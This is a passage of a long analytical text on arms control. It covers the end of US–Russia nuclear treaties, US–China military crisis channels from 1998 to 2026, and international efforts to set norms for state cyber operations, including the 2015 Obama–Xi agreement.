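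Restraint is harder with AI than it was with biological weapons. Nixon gave up a weapon that he considered nearly useless, while American and Chinese leaders expect AI to make their countries richer and stronger. Verification could be easier, however, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, and a small hidden laboratory cannot do it. Inspectors might count chips and check large training runs, as later proposals suggest, but they would have to do so before training finished and copies could spread.

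## The end of nuclear treaties and the record of US–China crisis channels, 1998–2026

By February 2026 the United States and Russia had no treaty limiting their long-range missiles, warheads or missile defences, but several of the warning arrangements they had set up alongside earlier treaties still worked. The United States and China have never agreed on such limits. They have had crisis channels since 1998, but China has repeatedly refused to use them when relations worsened.

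### How the treaty limits ended

The ABM Treaty ended without any accusation of cheating. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave Russia the required six months' notice of withdrawal. He argued that the treaty kept the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states that had a few missiles. The Russian president, Vladimir Putin, called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia. Three weeks before it took effect, the two men signed a new treaty on warhead numbers, which had no verification rules of its own.

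The withdrawal also ended START II, which had been signed in 1993 but was not yet in force. It would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, the weapons Smith had wanted to stop in 1969. Russia's parliament had made its approval depend on the ABM Treaty, and on 14 June 2002, the day after the American withdrawal, Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II. In 2018 Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone as answers to American missile defence. The United States then had 44 interceptors protecting its territory from long-range missiles, far too few to stop a Russian attack, but Russian planners had to allow for what the United States might build later.

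The INF Treaty ended in a dispute that inspectors could no longer help to settle, because their right to visit had expired in 2001. In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile of a banned range, which Washington later identified as the 9M729. American officials said that Russian engineers had first flown the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and had then flown it a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile of banned range, though no single flight combined that range with a mobile launcher. Russia said the missile's range was 480 kilometres.

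Russia also accused the United States of violating the treaty. Its most serious charge concerned an American missile-defence site in Romania, whose launchers were similar to those that fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships. Washington replied that the Romanian launchers lacked the software and equipment to fire Tomahawks. In January 2019 Russia showed the 9M729's canister and launcher to foreign officers, but the Americans stayed away because a static display could not show how far the missile flies. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later the United States fired a Tomahawk from a ground launcher of the same family as those in Romania. The test made the Russian complaint harder to dismiss, though it did not prove that the Romanian site had broken the treaty.

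The American case was still stronger than Russia's. It convinced the NATO allies, and Moscow had denied for years that the missile existed. Washington also had a separate reason to leave. China had never joined the treaty, and most of its missiles had ranges that the treaty prohibited for the United States.

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also provided a way to count the warheads inside a missile, which the negotiators of 1972 had failed to find. Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors chose one missile, the hosts opened it with covers draped over the warheads, and the inspectors counted the shapes. They could check the number without learning the design,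 which made this one of the few practical ways around the transparency–security trade-off. The rule for bombers was cruder, since each counted as one warhead however many it could carry.

Verification of New START broke down before the treaty's limits expired. Both sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume, claiming that Western sanctions and visa rules kept its own inspectors from travelling. On 21 February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia promised to respect the limits, but both governments stopped exchanging the data needed to check compliance. The US State Department later judged that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit at times in 2024. As with SALT II, both sides more or less kept to the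 limits for a few years with little to enforce them.

New START allowed only one extension, which the two governments used in 2021, so it had to end on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's ceilings for another year if the United States did the same. The offer did not include inspections. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally accepted it.

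### No ceiling and no negotiation

Some restraint seemed possible at first. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), a podcast published two days after the treaty expired, discusses a reported handshake deal under which both sides would do nothing drastic for six months while they talked about the outlines of a new agreement. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that month that Russia would stay within the treaty's limits as long as the United States did.

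The six months passed without negotiations. On 5 August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Washington wanted a "better" agreement that included China. Its source said that no dialogue was under way and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026)). Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, blamed the United States, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026). He said Washington had declared itself ready to use its spare nuclear capability, by which he presumably meant warheads in storage. His explanation leaves out Russia's suspension of the treaty three years earlier. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" because experts would need a long time to finish them (DeCamp's *Kremlin Says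 US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026)).

Russia and the United States could both expand their deployed nuclear forces quickly. In their last official counts, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads in September 2022 and the United States 1,419 in March 2023. The Federation of American Scientists has estimated that each could roughly double its deployed force by loading stored warheads onto the missiles and bombers it already has. Neither government now has to tell the other if it does this.

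China's build-up makes a new treaty harder to negotiate. The Pentagon put the Chinese arsenal at more than 600 warheads in 2024 and expects it to pass 1,000 by 2030. American officials who once needed to match only Russia now want enough weapons to deter both countries, and they are reluctant to accept a ceiling that binds only one of them. China has long replied that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). Equal ceilings would encourage China to build more warheads, but a lower ceiling for China would make its inferiority permanent.

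Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, where Trump raised the prospect of cutting nuclear arsenals, according to Open Magazine's *‘A nuclear war cannot be won’* (2026). In their joint statement, they repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but did not commit to cuts (Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026)). The leaders set no timetable, and Putin said that the statement had no ambitious goals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

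Three days before the summit, the US ambassador to NATO said a new treaty among all the nuclear powers was possible, according to RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026). China did not commit to one in Shenzhen. In Cole's *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit* (2026), William Yang of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, said Beijing had avoided a three-way nuclear negotiation that it considers unfair. China did accept a three-way risk dialogue, at least on paper, which is more than it had previously offered the United States and Russia.

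### The warnings that outlived the treaties

In April 1988 Washington and Moscow opened Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in the US State Department and the Soviet defence ministry. Duty staff work around the clock and exchange written messages in set formats over a dedicated link. The staff do not negotiate, and leaders use the hotline in a crisis. The centres handled routine traffic for the INF Treaty and New START, including more than 25,000 messages under New START. A separate 1987 agreement established the centres, so they did not close when the treaties ended.

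The centres still carry warnings of missile tests. Under an agreement of May 1988, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice gives the planned date, launch area and impact area. When Putin suspended New START, his government promised to continue these notices. In March 2023 Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, caused alarm by saying that Russia had stopped all notifications, but he clarified a day later that he had not meant launch notices.

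On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new medium-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. It carried no nuclear warhead, but the United States could not have known that from the launch. The INF Treaty, which would have banned the missile, had ended five years earlier, and the 1988 agreement does not cover missiles of that range. The United States was also arming Ukraine. Russia still sent a warning through the centres about half an hour before the launch, because a mistaken American response would have endangered Russia too.

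A launch warning is useful only if it reaches the people watching the radar. In January 1995 Norway notified Russia before launching a scientific rocket, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. Their alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides activated the briefcase used to order a nuclear strike. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to build a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would monitor missile-warning data together. Although both governments wanted to avoid false alarms, the centre never opened, largely because they could not settle questions of tax and legal liability.

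Other contacts have been less durable. Washington suspended its talks with Moscow on nuclear stability after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but kept the centres open. The two countries' senior military dialogue lapsed in 2021. On 5 February 2026, the day New START expired, the US military announced that they had agreed to restore the dialogue.

### US–China channels from 1998 to 2018

The American and Chinese defence chiefs signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It had the same purpose as the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, but it only set a schedule of meetings on safety and included no rules for captains. The two governments also agreed that year to set up a direct telephone line between their presidents.

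In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, killing three people. President Bill Clinton called it a mistake and tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin, but Jiang did not take a call from him for about a week.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft about 110 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan with its crew of 24. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers. He called his contacts, but for about twelve hours nobody would talk to him. China held the crew for eleven days and released them after Prueher signed a letter saying the United States was "very sorry" about the pilot's death and the unauthorised landing.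 The two militaries held a special meeting under the maritime agreement that September, by which time they could only review what had gone wrong.

Over the next fifteen years the United States and China added a telephone link between their defence ministries (2008) and non-binding rules of behaviour for encounters between ships (2014) and aircraft (2015). A Chinese destroyer still passed within about 40 metres of the American destroyer *Decatur* in the South China Sea in September 2018. That autumn Washington imposed sanctions on a Chinese military department for buying Russian weapons, and Beijing called off military talks. ChinaFile's *The Future of China-U.S. Military Relations* (2019), a discussion among specialists, cited these months as showing how easily the relationship could deteriorate after several fairly stable years.

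The table lists the main cases in which Beijing closed a channel or declined to use one.

| Trigger | What Beijing refused or suspended | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Embassy bombing, May 1999 | President's telephone call | About a week |
| Aircraft collision, April 2001 | Ambassador's calls | About 12 hours |
| Taiwan arms sale, January 2010 | Senior military visits and talks | Most of a year |
| Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | Three sets of military talks | 15 months |
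| Balloon, February 2023 | Defence ministers' call | 14 months |
| Taiwan arms sales, July 2024 | Nuclear talks | Open-ended |
| Taiwan arms sales, November 2024 | Defence ministers' meeting | About 10 months |

The interruptions have become longer. The early ones followed an accident or an attack that Washington called a mistake, and they ended once the immediate anger passed. Most of the later ones were protests against American policy on Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory, and that policy did not change.

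### The break of 2022 and its repair

Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. China responded with large exercises around the island and fired missiles into the surrounding waters. On 5 August, while the exercises continued, it cancelled calls between regional commanders, the annual defence policy talks and the meetings under the maritime agreement. The same announcement suspended cooperation on climate change and illegal drugs, so Beijing was treating military safety like other forms of cooperation that it could withdraw. The United States postponed a routine test of an intercontinental missile to avoid misunderstanding.

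On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. The Chinese defence ministry declined, saying that Washington had failed to create the right atmosphere for a conversation when it shot down the balloon. American officials saw the tension as the reason to call. The two countries' top diplomats still met in Munich two weeks later.

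In March 2023 China appointed Li Shangfu, whom the United States had sanctioned in 2018, as defence minister. Beijing would not agree to a formal meeting while the sanctions remained. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. The lack of talks left the two militaries with fewer ways to discuss the interceptions, but it probably did not cause them, because many took place before August 2022.

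Li lost his post in October 2023, and on 15 November Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in California to restore the military channels. The two countries' most senior generals spoke in December, defence policy officials met in January, and the maritime talks resumed in early April. Austin first spoke with the new minister, Dong Jun, on 16 April (Robertson, 2024, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*).

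American and Chinese officials met in Washington on 6 November 2023 for their first discussion of nuclear arms control in nearly five years, but the talks did not get beyond that meeting. In July 2024 China's foreign ministry halted preparations for a second round and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. In November Dong declined to meet Austin during a conference in Laos. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) describes this as the first breakdown in a year. Yet the two navies held their annual maritime meeting that month. Beijing's protest was more selective than that of 2022, because it refused only the meeting that would attract attention and kept the one that dealt with ships.

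### Insurance or reward

American officials usually describe crisis channels as insurance. In their view, two militaries that operate close together will eventually have an accident, and they need the line most when their governments are angriest. Beijing has often treated the channels as a sign of good relations. By that logic, if the United States has damaged the relationship, it should repair the damage first, and answering its calls as usual would suggest that the offence did not matter. Suspending talks also lets China protest without using force and, as Jervis's point about threats to walk out implies, may win concessions.

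Chinese officials also object to safety rules because they fear that a rule for conducting a surveillance flight safely would imply that the flight is legitimate. They sometimes compare such rules to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed. Nearly all the dangerous encounters happen close to China's coast, where American aircraft collect intelligence and American warships sail to contest Chinese claims. China says that a coastal state may restrict foreign military activity in its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from shore, and the United States disagrees.

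This objection is partly valid. The Incidents at Sea Agreement was easier to accept because American and Soviet ships harassed each other in many seas, so both navies gained protection. An agreement with China would mainly protect American crews near China. Still, the fighter pilot who died in 2001 was Chinese, and Chinese warships now sail off Alaska. Both facts give Beijing more reason to want rules that protect both sides.

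Neither doctrine explains every case. The United States broke off its stability talks with Russia in 2022, so it too suspends dialogue to show disapproval, although it tends to keep emergency lines open. China has also used its channels in tense moments. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, saw intelligence that Chinese leaders feared an American attack. His counterpart, Li Zuocheng, took his call, and Milley assured him that none was coming. The message was reassuring and private, and neither side had to overlook an insult.

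Chinese officers may also stay silent because they have no instructions. The armed forces answer to the Communist Party's leaders, and an officer who picks up the telephone before those leaders have settled on a position takes a personal risk. That could explain twelve hours of silence in 2001, but not fifteen months without talks.

China is willing to give advance notice of some missile launches. China and Russia have had an agreement since 2009 to notify each other of ballistic missile launches. China has no such agreement with the United States, but in September 2024, two months after halting the nuclear talks, it told Washington in advance that it would fire an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. Giving notice of a launch is easier for Beijing than agreeing to safety rules for surveillance flights, because it does not imply that China accepts anything the American military does.

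Refused calls greatly reduce the value of a channel. In the earlier example of an accident that a rival might mistake for an attack, a warning left the sender 1.5 better off. If the rival answers only one call in three during a crisis, and a refused call does no harm, the expected gain falls to 0.5. How often the line works in quiet months doesn't affect this result.

### The memorandum promised in September 2026

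Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) includes the AI dialogue and incident channel in its list of eight "deliverables and understandings". A closing paragraph after the list states that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Wang Zichen, of a think tank in Beijing, saw the emphasis on military dialogue and crisis management as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two presidents (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

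The US–China crisis communications group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), which gives the American account, calls the meeting annual and reports that officials discussed additional channels and quicker ways to communicate. The Chinese defence ministry counts it as the group's fourth meeting, although the first took place in October 2020. Asked about reports that the US defence secretary and Pacific commander might soon visit China, the ministry's spokesman, Chen Xi, confirmed neither trip. He said the two sides had discussed how to avoid misunderstanding, and hoped better communication would "add positive factors" to the relationship (Xinhua's *国防部：中美两国防务部门就各层级交流对话保持沟通协调* (2026)), wording that still ties the channel to the state of relations.

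Negotiators were trying to finish the memorandum before the Shenzhen summit. Церковный (2026), in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*, cites a South China Morning Post report that disagreements inside the American administration had slowed the talks. If that is right, the United States was delaying the kind of agreement it had urged China to accept for two decades, while Xi called for crisis communication mechanisms at the summit.

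The presidents have made "strategic stability" the official goal of the US–China relationship, but Beijing has not necessarily adopted the American doctrine. Yang (2026) reports in *Why US and China struggle to reach a consensus over future relationship* that speakers at a forum in Beijing in July could not agree on what strategic stability would look like. American arms controllers normally use the phrase for a nuclear balance in which neither side gains by striking first. Beijing uses it for the whole relationship, including Taiwan, so it could still treat an arms sale to Taiwan as a breach of stability and suspend a channel in response.

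The summit ended without an announcement that the two sides had signed the memorandum. The next day, 20 November, Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reviewed the year's military contacts and reported a new meeting under the 1998 maritime agreement, but it did not mention a completed memorandum. Neither government has published a draft. To improve on the existing channels, the memorandum would need to set a deadline for each side to answer and bar both from suspending the line over a political dispute.

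## Agreements on cyber operations, 1998–2026

The crisis channels between Washington and Beijing mostly concern ships, aircraft and missiles, which both sides can see. Governments have also spent almost three decades trying to agree on rules for cyber operations, in which a state enters another country's computer networks to spy on or damage them. So far they have produced eleven voluntary norms, a few contact lines and one specific promise, made by Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping in September 2015. That promise is the best test of whether such rules change behaviour, because a private company counted Chinese intrusions before and after it.

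### Why nobody can count cyber weapons

A cyber weapon is mostly code that exploits a flaw in other people's software. Copying it takes almost no effort, so a limit on numbers, like the 1972 limit on missile launchers, would not restrain anyone. Copies can also reach other countries' hackers. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had kept secret. By the end of June, North Korean and Russian hackers had each used one of them in attacks that spread around the world.

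The transparency–security trade-off is most severe for attack code, which works only until someone repairs the software flaw it exploits. An inspector who sees the code can disarm it by warning the software's maker, whereas inspecting a missile need not make it any less dangerous.

Spying and attack also look alike at first. A hacker who wants to read a power company's files and one who wants to cut off the power both start by breaking in, stealing passwords and staying hidden. The company may not learn which it is dealing with until the power goes out.

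Proving who carried out a cyberattack is also difficult. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American security company FireEye, describes the evidence investigators combine: the scale of an operation, the tools, the choice of victims, and slips such as language settings or regular working hours. Attackers can plant false clues. When Russian military hackers disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, they made their code resemble North Korea's. Governments may have better evidence from their own spying, but publishing it could show the rival how they got it.

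In the repeated game, these problems lengthen k, the delay before a victim responds to cheating. A victim may need months to notice an intrusion and more months to trace it. It may also punish the wrong state, which cannot happen under the game's assumptions.

### From a Russian resolution to eleven norms

Russia brought the subject to the United Nations in October 1998 with a draft resolution that asked governments whether it was advisable to develop "international legal regimes" for information networks, according to the UN's *Texts Address, Among Others, Information Security, Security Assurances to Non-Nuclear-Weapon States* (1998). The final version referred only to "principles", and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote, according to *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunications* (2019), a fact sheet from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. Russia has wanted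 a binding treaty ever since. The United States and its allies have preferred to apply existing law, partly because the Russian idea of "information security" covers political content that a government finds threatening.

Small groups of government experts, who decided by consensus, did most of the early work. Kastelic (2026) recounts in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* that the 2010 group found no shared understanding of which norms applied, and that the 2013 group agreed that international law applied. In June 2015 a group from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, recommended eleven voluntary norms.

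The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) recommends that states not knowingly let others use their territory for illegal cyber acts. They should not attack the emergency teams that repair networks, or use their own teams to attack. They should help a country whose vital services are under attack if it asks, encourage people to report software flaws, and consider all the evidence before deciding who caused an incident.

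Under the most important norm, states should not damage critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water systems, through cyber activity that breaks their "obligations under international law". The report adds that the norms do not restrict anything the law otherwise allows, so a state may still attack a power station if it believes the laws of war permit it. The norm also covers only damage, so a state can break into the power station's computers and keep its access for later without breaching it.

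A Russian expert joined the consensus on the report's norms in June 2015. On 23 December, the General Assembly called on states to follow the report. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. The US Justice Department later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

### The breakdown of 2017

The next group's 25 members could not agree on a report because they disputed what a victim may do in reply. Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017) lists three additions that a few states rejected: a right to respond to illegal acts, the right of self-defence, and international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. The first was a veiled reference to countermeasures, otherwise illegal steps that a victim may take to make an offender stop.

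In 2017, Cuba objected that the UN group's text would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations and excuse punishment by any state that claimed to be a victim (Rodríguez, 2017, *Declaration by Miguel Rodríguez, Representative of Cuba, at the Final Session*). The United States replied that governments that would not affirm the text's rules seemed to believe they could act in cyberspace without limits (Markoff, 2017, *Explanation of Position at the Conclusion of the 2016-2017 UN Group*).

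Accounts of the failure differ. According to one, summarised in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Year in Review* (2017), the experts had agreed on about 95 percent of the report and only Cuba's last-minute resistance stopped them. According to the other, the great powers' positions were irreconcilable, so the collapse was inevitable. The group's chairman told the United Nations that he kept looking for a compromise for weeks afterwards, which suggests he thought one was possible. But the missing 5 percent was about enforcement, where the powers' interests differed most. The Cipher Brief attributes the Russian and Chinese objections to fear of American retaliation and to China's sense that it lagged in capability.

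Just Security considers the objections indefensible, because no international lawyer could deny that these rules apply to cyber operations. The legal argument is convincing, but Cuba had a point about policy. A right to retaliate most helps states that can trace attacks and convince others of their findings, and in 2017 that mainly meant the United States.

The group's last scheduled session ended on 23 June 2017. Four days later Russian military hackers released NotPetya, destructive code that they had hidden in updates to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread to companies in dozens of countries and caused $10 billion in damage, according to a White House estimate.

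In 2018 the General Assembly set up two rival processes, an American-backed expert group and a Russian-backed working group open to every country. Both reached consensus in 2021 and reaffirmed the eleven norms. The expert group also explained how states should carry out each norm. It accepted that humanitarian law applies to cyber operations in armed conflict, which settled one of the three disputes of 2017.

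### A permanent forum

A second open working group met from 2021 to 2025. Kastelic describes a lasting split between most of the states that spoke, which wanted to carry out the existing norms, and a smaller number, including Russia, Iran and Cuba, which wanted new or binding ones. The group's final report of July 2025 outlined a permanent body on information and communications technology, the Global Mechanism (IISD, 2025).

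The UN Global Mechanism on ICT security first met in March 2026 but did not agree on an agenda or on who should lead its two specialist groups, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments* (2026). Delegates adopted an agenda at the first full session in July. At that session, China complained that the chair had appointed the groups' leaders without consensus and warned that choosing topics by counting supporters would amount to voting, according to the machine transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia repeated its call for binding agreements.

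EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) points out that a permanent body loses the deadline that used to force states to compromise. It also notes that governments blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part. A single state could block an applicant without giving a reason. Many of those excluded run networks or investigate attacks and could have told delegates what was happening.

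The forum's most practical inheritance is a directory of officials whom governments can contact about a serious cyber incident. Governments launched it in 2024, and EU Cyber Direct thinks they could turn it into a working crisis channel. The forum's two specialist groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA. One will deal with new threats to critical infrastructure and the other with helping countries protect it.

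The UN talks have survived the annexation of Crimea, the war in Ukraine and attacks by several participants. At the new forum in July 2026, Iran accused the United States and Israel of more than 100 cyberattacks a day on its infrastructure during the war of February 2026, according to a UN transcript. The forum has no investigators to check the figure.

### Lines to Moscow and Beijing

The United States also negotiated directly with its two main rivals. In June 2013, Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on three communication links for cyber incidents. Their countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical warnings, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers would relay urgent questions, and a telephone line would connect the White House's cybersecurity coordinator with a senior official at Russia's Security Council.

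Washington used the arrangement in 2016, after Russian intelligence had broken into the Democratic Party's computers and passed on stolen emails for publication. On 31 October, eight days before the presidential election, the administration sent Moscow a message through the risk reduction centres, warning that international law applied in cyberspace and that the United States would hold Russia to it. American officials later said they had seen no attempt to change votes on election day. Nobody outside Moscow knows whether the message prevented an attempt or Russia had never planned one, and the stolen emails kept appearing until the vote. The administration used the line to deliver a threat, which is a legitimate use of a crisis channel but different from preventing a misunderstanding.

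In 2021, after criminals based in Russia attacked an American fuel pipeline and a large meat producer, President Joe Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of sixteen kinds of infrastructure that should be off limits, and the two governments began expert talks. The one visible result came in January 2022, when Russian police arrested members of REvil, one of the gangs Washington had named. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and the talks ended.

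The United States and China set up a cyber working group in 2013, but it lasted less than a year. On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, the first such case against employees of a foreign government. Beijing denied the charges and immediately suspended the group.

### What Obama and Xi promised

American officials objected to China stealing designs and business plans and giving them to Chinese companies. They did not propose to stop stealing military and diplomatic secrets, as all large states do. The distinction served American interests, because Washington said it did not spy for its own firms and so would give up nothing. Edward Snowden's disclosures of American surveillance in 2013 made the complaint harder to press, since Chinese newspapers could call it hypocritical.

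In April 2015 Obama gave the United States a stronger threat by signing an order that let him freeze the property of foreign hackers and those who profited from them. At the end of August, a few weeks before Xi's first state visit, newspapers reported that Obama was preparing to use the order against Chinese companies. On 16 September he called the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* (2015). Xi had sent his security chief to Washington the week before to negotiate.

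The two presidents announced the result on 25 September. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), the central promise was that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" cyber theft of intellectual property, including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

The promise did not cover spying for national security. That summer the United States had disclosed that hackers, whom officials believed to be Chinese, had taken the personnel files of more than 21 million people from a government office. The head of American intelligence said his agencies would have done the same given the chance. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the promise also depended on intent. An investigator may establish that Chinese hackers copied the plans of a navigation system but not know whether the plans went to a shipbuilder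 or to the navy. A government that paid contractors could also deny that it "knowingly" supported what they did outside working hours.

Both governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime. Ministers would meet twice a year to review the responses, and a hotline would handle disputes about the requests. The hotline served police and prosecutors, so it was narrower than a military crisis line. A separate group of senior experts would discuss norms.

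At a 2015 news conference with Xi Jinping, President Obama said he could still impose sanctions for past or future theft. "The question now is, are words followed by actions?" he said (Obama, 2015). China later made similar promises to Britain, Australia and the G20 group of large economies (Council on Foreign Relations, 2017).

### What FireEye counted

In June 2016 FireEye published a study of 72 hacking groups that it believed worked from China or for Chinese interests. It used evidence from its investigations for clients and from sensors it ran in their networks, and counted only intrusions in which the hackers had got in from outside. It found 262 between early 2013 and May 2016, of which 182 hit organisations in the United States and 80 hit those in 25 other countries. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that monthly intrusions fell from more than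 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016.

The fall was over 90 percent, but most of it came too early for the agreement to have caused it. FireEye dated the decline from the middle of 2014, with a further drop just before Xi's visit. The table compares that date with the main explanations.

| Possible cause | Date | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| First detailed public report on a Chinese army hacking unit | February 2013 | Over a year before the fall |
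| Charges against five army officers | May 2014 | Just before the fall |
| Threat of sanctions | April–September 2015 | About a year into it |
| Obama–Xi agreement | September 2015 | Over a year into it |
| Army reorganisation that created a new cyber force | December 2015 | About 18 months into it |

The charges fit the timing best, although one coincidence is weak evidence. The army reorganisation fits worst if judged by its formal date, but Xi had begun centralising control of cyber policy in February 2014 and was punishing officers who used state resources for private business. Some army hackers had probably been stealing on the side, and they would have been the first to stop. FireEye credited all of these causes together and called the agreement "one point amongst dramatic changes". Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, told reporters that the threat of sanctions had also helped, according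 to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* (2016).

The charges ended the working group, but if they did matter, they may have done more to reduce the theft than the group had.

Sceptics suspected that Chinese hackers had become better at hiding. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected. If the true number had not changed, a fall in its count from 70 to 5 would mean that the share it detected had shrunk by a factor of 14, for example from 42 percent to 3 percent. A drop that large in two years is unlikely, but it is quite possible that hackers both broke in less often and hid better. If they broke in half as often, the detected share would need to shrink only by a factor of seven, and by less if they had also moved to companies that were not FireEye's clients.

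The blog emptywheel also noted that companies often discover an intrusion long after it begins, so counts for the most recent months would be too low. This affects the figures for early 2016 more than the decline in late 2014. FireEye had no commercial reason to invent a decline. In August 2016 it announced job cuts and lowered its revenue forecast for the year by more than $60 million, partly because its investigations had become smaller and shorter (IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* (2016)).

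The theft never stopped completely. The security company CrowdStrike reported attempts to hack American technology and drug companies from the day after the announcement. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. In several cases it saw them install backdoors but did not see them take data. Some of the targets had military uses, so breaking into them did not clearly violate the promise. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be complying, but the Obama administration was not yet ready to say so.

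### The American findings of 2018

The ministers met three times under Obama. The Trump administration replaced their talks with a broader law enforcement dialogue, held once, in October 2017.

In March 2018 the US Trade Representative reported that China was still using cyber theft to help its industries, and a follow-up in November found the intrusions more frequent and more sophisticated. That month Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the limits of the 2015 agreement. In December the Justice Department charged two men who, it alleged, had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. Their group had broken into companies that manage other firms' computer systems and used that access to reach clients in at least twelve countries.

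The Trade Representative's report was the legal basis for tariffs on Chinese goods, so the administration had a motive to find a violation. The criminal case is stronger evidence. Britain and other allies issued statements supporting it, and China denied all the allegations.

These cases suggest that part of the decline came from a change in who did the hacking. The officers charged in 2014 belonged to the army, whose hackers were numerous and careless. By 2018 American prosecutors were mostly charging people linked to the Ministry of State Security, which used contractors and hid its work better. On this reading, China reduced the easily detected theft, which was doing it more harm than good, and kept or rebuilt a form that was harder to detect. The promise still seems to have had some effect for a year or two, while the threat behind it was recent and Beijing hoped for good relations. Once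 Washington was preparing tariffs anyway, China had less to lose by breaking the promise.

### Volt Typhoon

The 2015 agreement dealt with theft, but hackers pose a greater danger when they get into water or power companies, where there is little worth stealing. In May 2023 Microsoft reported that a Chinese state group it called Volt Typhoon had broken into critical infrastructure on Guam, home to important American bases, and elsewhere in the United States. The following February American agencies and their allies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt communications, energy, transport and water systems in a crisis or war. It had been inside some networks for at least five years. Its members used stolen passwords and ordinary administrative tools, so their activity looked much like that of staff.

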